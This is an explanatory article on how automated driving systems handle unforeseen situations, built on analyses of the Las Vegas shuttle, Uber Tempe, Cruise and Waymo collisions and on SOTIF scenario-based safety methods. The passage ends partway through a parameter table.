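# How autonomous vehicles are made reliable in situations their developers did not anticipate

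## The Las Vegas shuttle collision and the terms it requires

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is engaged. Companies use these systems in robotaxis, small shuttle buses and goods vehicles, with or without an employee on board. Developers write rules for the traffic they expect, train software on recordings of driving, and test the result on public roads and in simulators. Vehicles still encounter situations that no rule, recording or test covered, and they have to respond anyway. Engineers disagree about how to make those responses safe and what evidence would show that they are.

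A very minor collision in Las Vegas in 2017 illustrates most of the problem, and it is unusually well documented. The fullest account is *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a brief from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. The board does not normally investigate collisions this minor. It sent investigators because this was the first crash of a self-driving vehicle in public service, according to a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Las Vegas' Driverless Shuttle Is Back In Service* (2017).

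### Eleven seconds on South 6th Street

On 8 November 2017, a free shuttle began carrying the public around a 0.6-mile loop in downtown Las Vegas. It was an Arma, an electric vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, built by the French company Navya. Keolis North America, a public transport operator, ran the shuttle and had tested it for three weeks beforehand, and the motoring association AAA sponsored it. Shortly after noon that day, with seven passengers and a Keolis attendant aboard, the shuttle turned north onto South 6th Street, where a delivery truck was reversing into an alley on the left.

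According to Navya's incident report, which NTSB investigators checked against video from the shuttle, the sensors detected the truck at 45 m and tracked it continuously. (The NTSB also says the shuttle's lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, have a range of 40 m in ideal conditions, and does not explain the difference.) At 30 m the shuttle began to slow. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 m from any obstacle in its path. When the shuttle was 3.1 m from the truck and moving at about 0.25 m/s, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution, and the shuttle stopped. The truck kept moving, and the attendant and passengers waved at its driver. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit the shuttle's lower left front corner, denting a fibreglass panel but injuring nobody.

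The reversing truck hit the shuttle with its front because it was articulated. It was a tractor pulling a 38-foot trailer on a pivot, and the two halves of such a vehicle move in different directions when it backs round a corner. To back the trailer into an alley on the left, the driver must eventually bring the tractor back into line with it. During that part of the manoeuvre the front wheels point left, so the tractor's rear rolls back to the left while its nose swings across the street to the right, where the shuttle was standing. When investigators put the truck back in its approximate position after the crash, the steering wheel was turned to the left. Jeff Zurschmeide, a Digital Trends (2017) reporter on board the shuttle, described the same movement. As the trailer went into the alley, the tractor came towards the passengers so slowly that he had time to take pictures.

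The truck closed a gap of about 3 m in 11 seconds, an average of roughly 0.3 m/s (arithmetic), or about a fifth of walking pace. It may have paused on the way, since its driver told investigators that he had waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley. The shuttle had begun tracking the truck well before stopping. Even at its top permitted speed of 25 km/h, the shuttle would have needed about 6 seconds to cover the distance between detection and standstill (arithmetic), and it drove well below that speed. Its sensors therefore tracked the truck for about 17 seconds or more before the collision. The NTSB's figures, published later, do not support what John Moreno of AAA told a reporter for Car and Driver's *Self-Driving-Shuttle Era Begins with a First-Day Crash in Vegas* (2017), that the shuttle had no time to do more than stop.

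### What could have used the time

Accounts conflict on whether the shuttle sounded a horn before the crash. A Keolis spokesman, Chris Barker, said that the shuttle's horn sounds when the lidars detect an object too close, and that it did so this time. Jalopnik noted at the time that Zurschmeide did not hear it, and the truck driver told the NTSB that there had been no warning. A windscreen camera recorded "an auditory signal" before the impact, but the NTSB does not identify it. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that an automatic warning sounded but was too quiet, or too unlike a horn, for the truck driver to notice in his cab. The attendant could have sounded a proper horn only from a hand-held controller, which he was not holding.

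Reversing slowly would have worked. Zurschmeide looked behind and saw about 20 feet (6 m) of empty street. At the truck's average speed, the shuttle would have taken about 20 seconds to back across it (calculated). The Arma was mechanically able to reverse, since its two ends are symmetrical and either can serve as the front, and Moreno said that it could shift into reverse. But nobody has shown that the software could put the shuttle into reverse by itself in traffic. The shuttle drove autonomously only along a predetermined path on a fully mapped route, and it could not leave that path even to pass a parked car. Digital Trends reported that reversing and honking were not in its program. By then the attendant had also pressed the emergency button as a precaution, which switched off the motor and applied three sets of brakes, so the shuttle could no longer move.

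The remaining option was manual control, using the hand-held controller, similar to a video-game pad, with which attendants steered the shuttle round obstacles or onto a tow truck. During the trip, the controller was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin. The attendant told investigators that he had thought of switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was Keolis policy. Navya's control centre in Lyon could in principle have driven the shuttle remotely, but network delay made that too dangerous. After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of every trip and keep it within reach.

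If the shuttle had stopped further back, none of these would have been necessary. The next day, Jim Park, an equipment editor with long experience of backing trucks into alleys, asked in *Truck Driver Gets the Blame in Driverless Shuttle Bus Crash* (Park, 2017) why the shuttle had come so close. The shuttle's sensors had detected the truck at 45 m, but its program applied the same 3 m gap to a truck halfway through a turn as to a parked car.

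### Whether the shuttle did what it was supposed to do

The city said in a statement the same day that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do" when its sensors registered the truck and it stopped (Vanian, 2017, *Self-Driving Bus Crashes on its First Day in Las Vegas*). The city added that a truck with the same sensors would have avoided the accident. Police cited the truck driver for improper backing, because the alley was one-way and for exit only.

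The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's backing into the alley, together with his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away to let him finish. It named as a contributing factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. The NTSB does not assign fault when it determines probable cause. Both findings concern people rather than the software, although the board's web page *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the system's capabilities among the issues the board examined. As of April 2026, the crash was one of only two involving a developmental automated driving system that the board had finished investigating.

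The truck driver had delivered downtown for at least 15 years, knew the shuttle was automated, and had seen it on test runs. When he started backing, he saw it turn into the street. He then checked the parked cars in front of his truck, glanced right and saw the shuttle halfway down the block, looked left at the pedestrian, and looked right again as he hit it. *Can We Trust Autonomous Vehicles?* (Park, 2019) reprinted part of his interview, in which he referred to the driverless shuttle as "he" and assumed that "he would stop a reasonable distance from a backing tractor trailer". Human drivers mostly do hang back from a truck in the middle of such a turn, and he had extended that expectation to the shuttle.

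Park complained that the shuttle's programming treated the truck as just an obstacle and did not account for its still being in motion. He thought the NTSB had missed this or chosen to ignore it. His case has weaknesses. The driver was backing where he should not have been, and Park himself had conceded in 2017 that the driver should have climbed out to look and probably should have had a spotter. Sight-line tests also showed that parts of the shuttle would have been visible from the cab. Still, the city's claim that the shuttle followed its program, though true, does not show that the program was adequate. A program that is safe only if every truck driver looks to the right in time will not be safe for long on a public street.

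### Perception, prediction and planning

Engineers commonly divide an automated driving system into stages, which helps to locate what went wrong. Perception turns raw sensor readings into a description of what is around the vehicle, where it is and how fast it is moving. Prediction estimates where each of those things will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses both to choose the vehicle's own path and speed, and sends them to the steering, motor and brakes. (Some newer systems learn all of this as a single model.) A weakness in an early stage weakens every later stage. *Redefining “Safety” for Self-Driving Cars*, a Scientific American article by a researcher who builds self-driving shuttles, makes the point that software with a poor picture of its surroundings cannot make a good decision about them.

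The shuttle's perception system worked on South 6th Street. Its computers tracked the truck from 45 m away until contact, using data from eight lidars, two stereoscopic cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors.

The critics' objection is strongest on prediction. The NTSB describes no forecasting by the shuttle, and the behaviour it records is what one would expect from a rule that uses only an object's present distance. If the shuttle had recognised at 30 or 40 m that the driver was about to swing the tractor across the street, it could have waited well clear. Once it had stopped, a much simpler prediction would have been enough. Extending the truck's tracked motion in a straight line would have shown the gap closing in about ten seconds, without any model of the driver's intentions.

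Even a perfect forecast would have been of limited use, because the planner had few options. The shuttle followed a fixed path, and there is no evidence that its software could select reverse, so its known options were to slow, stop and wait. According to the essay in Scientific American, self-driving vehicles usually respond to something outside their programming by halting or pulling over and waiting for the situation to change. In this case, the situation got worse while the shuttle waited.

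### The conditions a system is built for, and the stop it falls back on

The operational design domain of an automated driving system is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. For example, the shuttle's licence from the Nevada motor vehicle department allowed it to drive on urban streets, at night and in rain, but excluded complex urban environments, highways, residential areas, unpaved or unmarked roads, fog, snow and ice. Keolis, Navya and AAA had narrowed the domain further by mapping every metre of the route and planning it with only right turns, which reduces conflicts with oncoming traffic.

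The collision took place well inside these limits, on a straight, level, dry street in clear weather. A domain of this kind specifies a place and its conditions, but very little about what other people may do there. Restricting the domain prevents whole classes of problems, such as misjudged left turns on this loop, but the shuttle still had to share the street with delivery trucks.

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot go on driving safely. Nevada's legal definition is narrower, covering only a vehicle without a human driver whose automated driving system has failed and can no longer drive. It calls for a "reasonable safe state", for which a complete stop may be enough. To get its permit, Keolis had to affirm that if the technology failed, the shuttle could alert its operator to take over or, with no operator aboard, reach a minimal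 risk condition. No technology failed in the collision, so these assurances did not apply. Whether a complete stop is safe depends on where the vehicle is and what is coming towards it, and the shuttle had stopped in the part of the street that the tractor was about to sweep.

### Edge cases, unfamiliar data and the long tail

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had let the shuttle into the country on condition that Keolis report crashes within 24 hours, and also near misses and "difficult edge cases that the system could not handle without further modification". In a footnote, the NTSB defined edge cases as problems or situations that occur only rarely. The truck's maneuver hardly fits that definition, because its driver covered the route two or three times a week and told investigators that backing into the alley was his normal procedure. He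 also said he had never seen the shuttle on South 6th Street before, so the maneuver may have been routine on that street but not have occurred during the shuttle's three weeks of testing.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives a definition that works better here in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He counts as an edge case anything missing from or under-represented in a system's training data, however common people may find it. Heavy parkas in summer count, and so do high-visibility vests if the training drives avoided roadworks. Koopman is writing about systems that learn from data, whereas a programmed rule governed the shuttle's stop, but his definition extends naturally to situations missing from or under-represented in a system's rules, tests or training data. A truck that keeps coming after the shuttle has stopped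 fits this broader definition.

Koopman accepts that, under this definition, any mistake by an automated vehicle counts as an edge case unless an equipment defect caused it, so calling a crash an edge case doesn't explain it or excuse anyone. Whether the developers should have anticipated the crash is a separate question. Dietterich (2024) helps with it in *AI in Open Worlds*, a set of lecture slides that distinguishes the possible universe, the known universe and the modelled universe. The Onewheel, a single-wheeled electric board that the slides present as a new object for automated cars, was once something no developer could have known about. In the Las Vegas collision, everyone knew that trucks reverse, but the shuttle's program had no adequate model of a reversing truck.

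Out-of-distribution is a statistical term for input that differs from the data a model was trained on. Koopman explains it with a simplified chart of driving data, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the clusters, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road falls far outside both, and the training gives the software no basis for any response. The standard remedy in either case is to collect more data of the missing kind.

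Some edge cases are hard to fix with that remedy because their individual elements are all familiar. Koopman's example is a stop sign, a pole and a person, all of which any good training set contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The Las Vegas collision also involved a combination of familiar elements. The NTSB lists cars backing out of parking spaces among the obstacles that the shuttle's lidars were there to detect. But the program had no response to a reversing vehicle that pivots in the middle and whose front swings towards a shuttle that has already stopped, while the vehicle's driver is looking the other way.

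*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical self-driving car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a failure. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six subsystems from 100. Most of these combinations will never cause a failure, but there are too many to check each one to find those that will.

The long tail consists of the many kinds of events that are each rare but together frequent enough to matter. Koopman illustrates it with the American Powerball lottery. Suppose someone tried to learn the lottery's payouts from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so there is only about a 0.3% chance that the sample contains a grand prize winner. The grand prize is a regular outcome of the lottery, and in that sense belongs to the distribution, but it would probably be missing from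 the data because the sample is too small. Severe crashes are similar in that they are very rare per mile but are the most important events in the data.

A single kind of rare event would be manageable, but vehicles on the road face many different kinds. As an invented example, suppose there are 100,000 kinds of unusual event, each occurring independently and once every 100 million km on average. A vehicle would then meet one of them every 1,000 km on average. After 10 million km, a test fleet would have had about 10,000 such encounters but seen fewer than one in ten of the kinds.

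## How developers come to miss a situation

A test fleet misses most kinds of rare event because it does not drive far enough. Developers also miss situations for reasons that have little to do with distance. Five well-documented collisions involved a woman pushing a bicycle, a city bus, a tow truck, an injured pedestrian and a police officer. Any engineer could have named these before the first test drive, yet each collision surprised the developers.

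Four of the five cases are no longer current. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, long ago corrected the fault behind its 2023 collisions. They are still worth studying because investigators and recall filings described the software's workings in more detail than companies usually do.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing: Tempe, March 2018

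On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system was on a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), killing her. This was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car.

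The car combined radar, lidar and camera readings to detect objects and work out where they were going (KPBS, 2019). According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. When it first detected her, the car was about 110 m away. Firm braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², would have stopped it in about 30 m (both distances are calculated).

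Two design decisions in the prediction software explain most of the delay. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions and partly from a goal attached to its class. A vehicle's goal was to continue along its lane, and the goal of a pedestrian near a crosswalk was to cross. Pedestrians anywhere else had no goal because the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (NTSB, quoted in Fortune, 2019). The software treated anything in the catch-all class "other" as stationary.

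The other decision was that the software would stop using an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, which left the object's motion unknown. The software first classified Herzberg as a "vehicle", based on radar. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the class changed to "other", and for the next two and a half seconds it alternated between the two before settling briefly on "bicycle". Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software in effect treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until about 1.5 seconds before impact.

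Rappler reported that 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent and then suppressed any extreme braking or steering. Uber had built in this one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake erratically. Even after the pause, the system would not brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the collision. The operator was responsible for handling emergencies, and she was looking down at her phone. Full braking at 1.2 seconds would probably not have avoided hitting Herzberg, but it could have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph (calculated assuming the brakes acted at once).

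The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

The situation was already familiar, since people everywhere cross roads away from crossings, some of them pushing bicycles. If the developers had included it in a list of foreseeable situations and checked the design against that list, they would have found the missing goal. The NTSB went further and described the safety risk that Uber failed to manage as "anticipated". A simulation might have been less effective than such a list, because many driving simulations give the planning software the correct class of every object. The changes of class that erased Herzberg's path would never have occurred in such a simulation.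 More recordings of people with bicycles could have made the classification steadier, but they would not have removed the rule that discarded an object's history, because engineers had written that rule by hand.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, removed the one-second pause, and left Volvo's safety systems running. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. That is evidence that Uber had repaired the fault behind this crash, but replaying one crash cannot show much about how the software would handle other situations.

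### A bus that bends: San Francisco, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated city bus. Many experts had thought such an accident nearly impossible for a car with lidar, radar and cameras, according to Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in her IEEE Spectrum essay *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

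Cruise explained the collision in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a formal filing with NHTSA that a product has a safety defect. According to the report, the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, which perceived both the front and rear sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front. The bus then slowed down. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, although the rear section was in full view and decelerating. The car braked too late to avoid the collision.

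The Cruise car let a guess about the part of the bus it could not see override its measurement of the part it could see. The guess had a reasonable basis, since a car should usually keep track of things that have passed out of sight, such as a child who has run behind a parked van, and the rear of an articulated vehicle generally follows the front. Cummings gives a different account, in which Cruise's model assumed the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data. Neither detail appears in the filing, which is the better guide to what Cruise reported. In Las Vegas, the shuttle apparently made no forecast of an articulated truck's movement, whereas the Cruise car made an elaborate forecast and relied on it too heavily.

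Articulated buses were common in San Francisco, and Cruise's engineers had clearly considered them, since the software distinguished the two sections. Adding "articulated bus" to a list of situations to prepare for would therefore have helped little. The fault appeared only when both sections were visible at first, the rear then completely blocked the front from view, and the bus braked close to the car within a few seconds. A simulator could vary the timing of those events thousands of times overnight. It would probably have found the fault if it modelled the bus as two linked bodies and gave the software only what the real sensors could see.

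There was also little time for road testing to reveal the fault. Cruise traced it to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision, so distance driven on earlier releases gave no information about it. When the collision happened, 300 copies of the affected software were in use, and Cruise knew of no other collision from the same cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses, also concerns a fault introduced by a software release.

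Cruise updated all its vehicles two days after the collision and said the same scenario would not recur. Its filing does not describe the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers corrected the handling of hidden parts in general or only those of articulated vehicles.

### A pickup facing the wrong way: Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling ahead of it. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody reported an injury. *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* (Cuthbertson, 2024) quotes Waymo's explanation that the software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup faced backwards and was angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. Waymo attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch"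 between the tow truck and the pickup, as quoted in Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole*.

Cars can't move sideways, so the direction a car points is normally an excellent clue to where it will be in two seconds. That clue fails for a vehicle on a tow hook. The pickup faced back towards the following traffic and off to one side, while the tow truck pulled it forward along the road. Waymo's explanation does not give the path that its software predicted, but a model that relied on the pickup's heading could well have predicted that it would move out of the way. The important word in Waymo's explanation is perhaps "persistent". A skidding car soon straightens up or stops, and its heading and motion agree again. The pickup stayed crooked for as long as the tow lasted, so a few more seconds of observation would have helped only if the software had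 begun to give more weight to the observed motion than to the heading.

Waymo maintained that the tow was improper. It no doubt was, but a vehicle on public roads has to be able to handle improper towing.

Tow trucks and pickups are ordinary, and tow trucks often pull vehicles backwards, but the angle of this pickup was unusual. Someone listing situations in advance would probably not have included a pickup towed backwards and crooked across two lanes, and a list that covered everything in this much detail would never end. A simulation can simply vary the angle of a towed vehicle, but the simulator may be built on the same assumption it is supposed to test. If every simulated vehicle moves in the direction it faces, no amount of searching will produce the pickup in Phoenix.

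More driving data would have helped only if the fleet had happened to encounter a tow like this one. The repeat collision also shows that a fault like this can cause more than one crash, because robotaxis with the same software tend to make the same mistake for as long as the cause is on the road. A second human driver who came upon the pickup would have judged it separately from the first and might well have avoided it.

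Waymo corrected the prediction software and filed its first recall in February 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles, according to Techopedia's *Waymo Issues Software and Mapping Recall Following Phoenix Collision*.

### Pulling over with a person under the car: San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m) and reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

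The car was following a sensible routine, because after a minor collision a car that stays in a traffic lane is a hazard to others, and the edge of the road is usually a better place to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise had programmed the car to either stay put or pull over, depending on the type of collision. The software classified this one as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) locates the defect in the "collision detection subsystem" and covers 950 copies of the software.

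The car pulled over as designed, but it was acting on a false description of its situation. Testing the pull-over routine on its own, however often, would only have confirmed that the routine worked.

Cruise was familiar with pedestrians, collisions and pull-overs, but the sequence was unusual, with one driver's collision putting a person, low on the ground, in another car's path. An engineer could have identified the danger quite quickly without imagining the whole sequence, by asking when it would be dangerous to start the pull-over routine. One answer is when somebody is under the car. Human drivers know not to move a car after hitting someone until they have found out where the person is.

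Real-world data would have been a poor guide to this situation. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and companies can stage such collisions only with dummies. Simulation could have supplied as many examples as Cruise wanted, but only if the runs continued after the first contact. If engineers end a test at the collision because the vehicle has already failed, they never see what it does next.

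Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. California suspended the company's licence to operate there, and Cruise then paused all its robotaxi operations, Engadget reported.

### An officer hidden by traffic: May 2026

The latest of the five collisions happened on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car-news site AutoSpies, describes what happened, paraphrasing Waymo's filing for recall 26E087. An officer signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A shorter Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over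 closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also states that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer.

A car can check a red light again at any moment, but an officer's raised hand may last only a second, and the order stands until the officer withdraws it. Software therefore has to store the order and keep obeying it even when no officer is in view. AutoSpies concludes that the car apparently forgot the instruction, but the software might instead have stored the order and let it expire too soon, or given it less weight than the evidence that the intersection was empty. The published accounts do not establish which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

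This situation seems ordinary. Obeying an officer's signals is part of learning to drive, and a robotaxi company would have been negligent to leave it off its list. Waymo had included it, since the car stopped. Traffic getting in the way was also to be expected, because an officer holds back one stream of vehicles to let another through, and the moving stream will often pass between the officer and the waiting vehicles. A list with the entry "officer signals stop" needed one more clause, "and then disappears from view". In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do in that case, along with other questions, such as what it should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. He wrote after the recall, when the problem of the disappearing officer was much easier to think of.

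A simulation could have revealed the fault if it included officers who gave signals and traffic that could hide them. More recordings of such intersections might also have helped a learned driving system. The system would have to learn to do nothing during the few seconds when the officer is out of sight, and it could not learn this from any number of recordings if it was trained on single moments without the preceding signal.

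Waymo began rolling out a software update in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, six months after the collision, according to AutoSpies. It filed the recall on 19 November, the same day as another recall over closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Cruise had updated its cars within two days of the bus collision, but the comparison is a little unfair because responding to an officer's order involves questions of authority and duration that avoiding the back of a bus does not. AutoSpies also attributes Waymo's late filing partly to discussions with NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control.

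### Assumptions that are nearly always right

In all five collisions the vehicle had detected the person or vehicle that mattered, at least for a time. Better sensors might have helped a little, for instance in finding a person under a car, but the main failures were in how the software interpreted the sensor readings. Each interpretation relied on an assumption that holds on almost every trip. Most people who cross a busy road do so at a crossing. The back of a bus follows its front, and vehicles travel in the direction they point. After a collision, it is better to leave the traffic lane than to block it. A vehicle can usually enter an intersection that looks clear.

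Assumptions like these survive testing because they are so nearly true. Every uneventful day on the road appears to confirm them, and the more reliable an assumption is, the longer a fleet can drive before it meets an exception. This is why a list of objects gives less protection than it seems to. Cruise had provided for articulated buses and Waymo for traffic officers, and their vehicles failed anyway, in circumstances where the provision did not fit. A list of the software's own assumptions, each with the question of when it would be false, would have had a better chance in at least four of the cases. (The angled pickup is the doubtful one.)

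This method of examining assumptions looks more effective after a crash, when everyone knows which ones to examine, than it is beforehand. An automated driving system rests on a great many assumptions. Its developers may never have put some of them into words, and a learned model has others that nobody wrote.

No simple correction covers all five, either. What a vehicle's software should retain, and for how long, depends on what the vehicle is detecting. Uber's software discarded an object's history that it should have kept, and Waymo's apparently failed to retain an officer's order. Cruise's car, however, hit the bus because its software kept relying on an earlier view of the front section when new evidence from the rear contradicted it.

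Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that automation has shifted human error in driving rather than removing it, from drivers to the people who write the code, whose mistakes are latent and harder to deal with. The Cruise bus collision fits this description closely, since the faulty software was on the road for ten weeks before the collision exposed the fault. The Tempe collision fits only in part, because it took a distracted operator as well as mistakes in the code. The companies generally had a remedy ready within days or months of a collision revealing a fault, but they had failed to find the fault beforehand.

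These five collisions cannot show how often each kind of mistake occurs, because they became public when something went wrong and a company or an investigator explained it. Nobody files a report when a robotaxi slows down in time for a vehicle being towed at an angle, and a company that finds a false assumption in its own simulator has little reason to announce it. Some vehicles may also have handled truly new objects well by braking for anything solid in the road. The five cases do show that a vehicle can fail around kinds of road users its developers knew well.

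## The case for listing foreseeable situations and setting rules for them

Uber's software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, and an engineer could have found that gap without a road test. Many safety engineers believe most surprises could be found this way. They think developers will meet few unforeseen situations on the road if they write down what a system assumes, work out when each assumption fails, and test the results. Standards bodies have turned this approach into procedures. The main standard is ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022.

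### Hazards in a system that works

Carmakers already had a standard, ISO 26262, for electronics and software that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers vehicles whose design falls short even though nothing has malfunctioned, a subject engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises ISO 21448 clause by clause. The standard's examples of causes include poor perception of the surroundings, a lack of robustness to varied sensor input, and decisions that differ from what people expect. The last cause fits the Las Vegas case, where the truck driver expected the shuttle to stop further back.

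The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously. The examples here involve the shuttle, and the one in area 4 is invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a parked car in the shuttle's path | Area 2: a truck swinging across the street, after the collision |
| Unknown | Area 4: a carnival float that the shuttle would handle by stopping | Area 3: the same truck, before the collision |

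Analysis and testing move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, where engineers can move them to area 1 by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptably low. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so removing a thousand rare scenarios could reduce risk less than removing a single common one. The standard requires an explicit evaluation of the risk from known scenarios and statistical evidence that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. It leaves developers a good deal of freedom in how to produce that evidence. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk.

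Much of the analysis is a search for triggering conditions, the circumstances that make a system behave hazardously even though nothing in it is broken. They do this by activating a weakness the system already has. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a driving function whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The weakness does not matter on a straight road, but a slower vehicle ahead on a bend activates it.

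The radar's weakness is a technical limit, but a specification can also be weak. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the standard's definition, which covers a specification that is "possibly incomplete". Navya's rule of stopping 3 m from any obstacle was incomplete in this sense because it contained no instruction for an obstacle that keeps coming. The truck's continued motion was the triggering condition. Distinguishing that condition from the incomplete rule lets engineers choose between repairing the rule and keeping the shuttle away from alleys where trucks reverse.

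### How an analysis produces scenarios

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual order of work. Engineers define the operational design domain, identify triggering conditions within it, build scenarios around them, turn the scenarios into exact tests, and decide what counts as a pass. The use case in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) adds only one triggering condition at a time in the first round, to make the cause of any misbehaviour easy to identify. This is a sensible start, but the first round would not have reproduced the Waymo collision of May 2026, which depended on both an officer's signal and traffic that hid the officer.

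One systematic way to find triggering conditions is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An annex to ISO 21448 illustrates the method, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) tries it out on an autonomous vehicle. In STPA, engineers list the commands that a controller can give. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. They then look for reasons why the controller might act in any of these unsafe ways.

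These prompts fit the earlier collisions well. Cruise's software commanded the car to pull over while a person was under it. Uber's software withheld hard braking for a second. Waymo's car stopped following the officer's instructions too soon, and the Las Vegas shuttle held its position for too long. The fit is easier to see in hindsight, but the prompts are the same for every command, so an engineer can work through them without knowing about any of these crashes.

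Companies also build scenarios by combining elements. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language that Waymo's engineers wrote to specify kinds of road user, where each one starts and ends, traffic signals, road features and manoeuvres. The engineers combine these elements and remove combinations that lie outside the operational design domain or cannot lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming vehicles that both turn right. They then add factors that make a conflict harder, for example a hidden road user, a steep hill or a low sun.

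Next, Waymo compares its collection of conflicts with records of crashes involving human drivers, to check that it includes every known type. Police reports contain little about the seconds before a crash, so Waymo also uses studies in which researchers recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors. It then adds any conflicts from its own test drives that the collection does not yet cover.

### A reversing truck at three levels of detail

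*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for describing scenarios, because engineers need to discuss them in words but computers need numbers. Others have widely adopted these levels. A functional scenario is described in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and a range of values for each, and can include how probable the values are and how they depend on one another. A concrete scenario has one exact value for every parameter.

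For the Las Vegas collision, the functional scenario might read: "An articulated truck is backing into an alley on the left. An automated shuttle approaches along the street, and the front of the tractor swings across the shuttle's lane." The table turns this into a logical scenario with ten parameters and gives two of the many concrete scenarios it covers. The first resembles the real collision and uses recorded or calculated figures for the trailer, the tractor's average speed, the distance and the road behind. The other values and all the ranges are invented.

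| Parameter | Range | Like Las Vegas | A harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer length | 8–16 m | 11.6 m | 16 m |
| Angle between tractor and trailer at the start | 0–80° | 50° | 20° |
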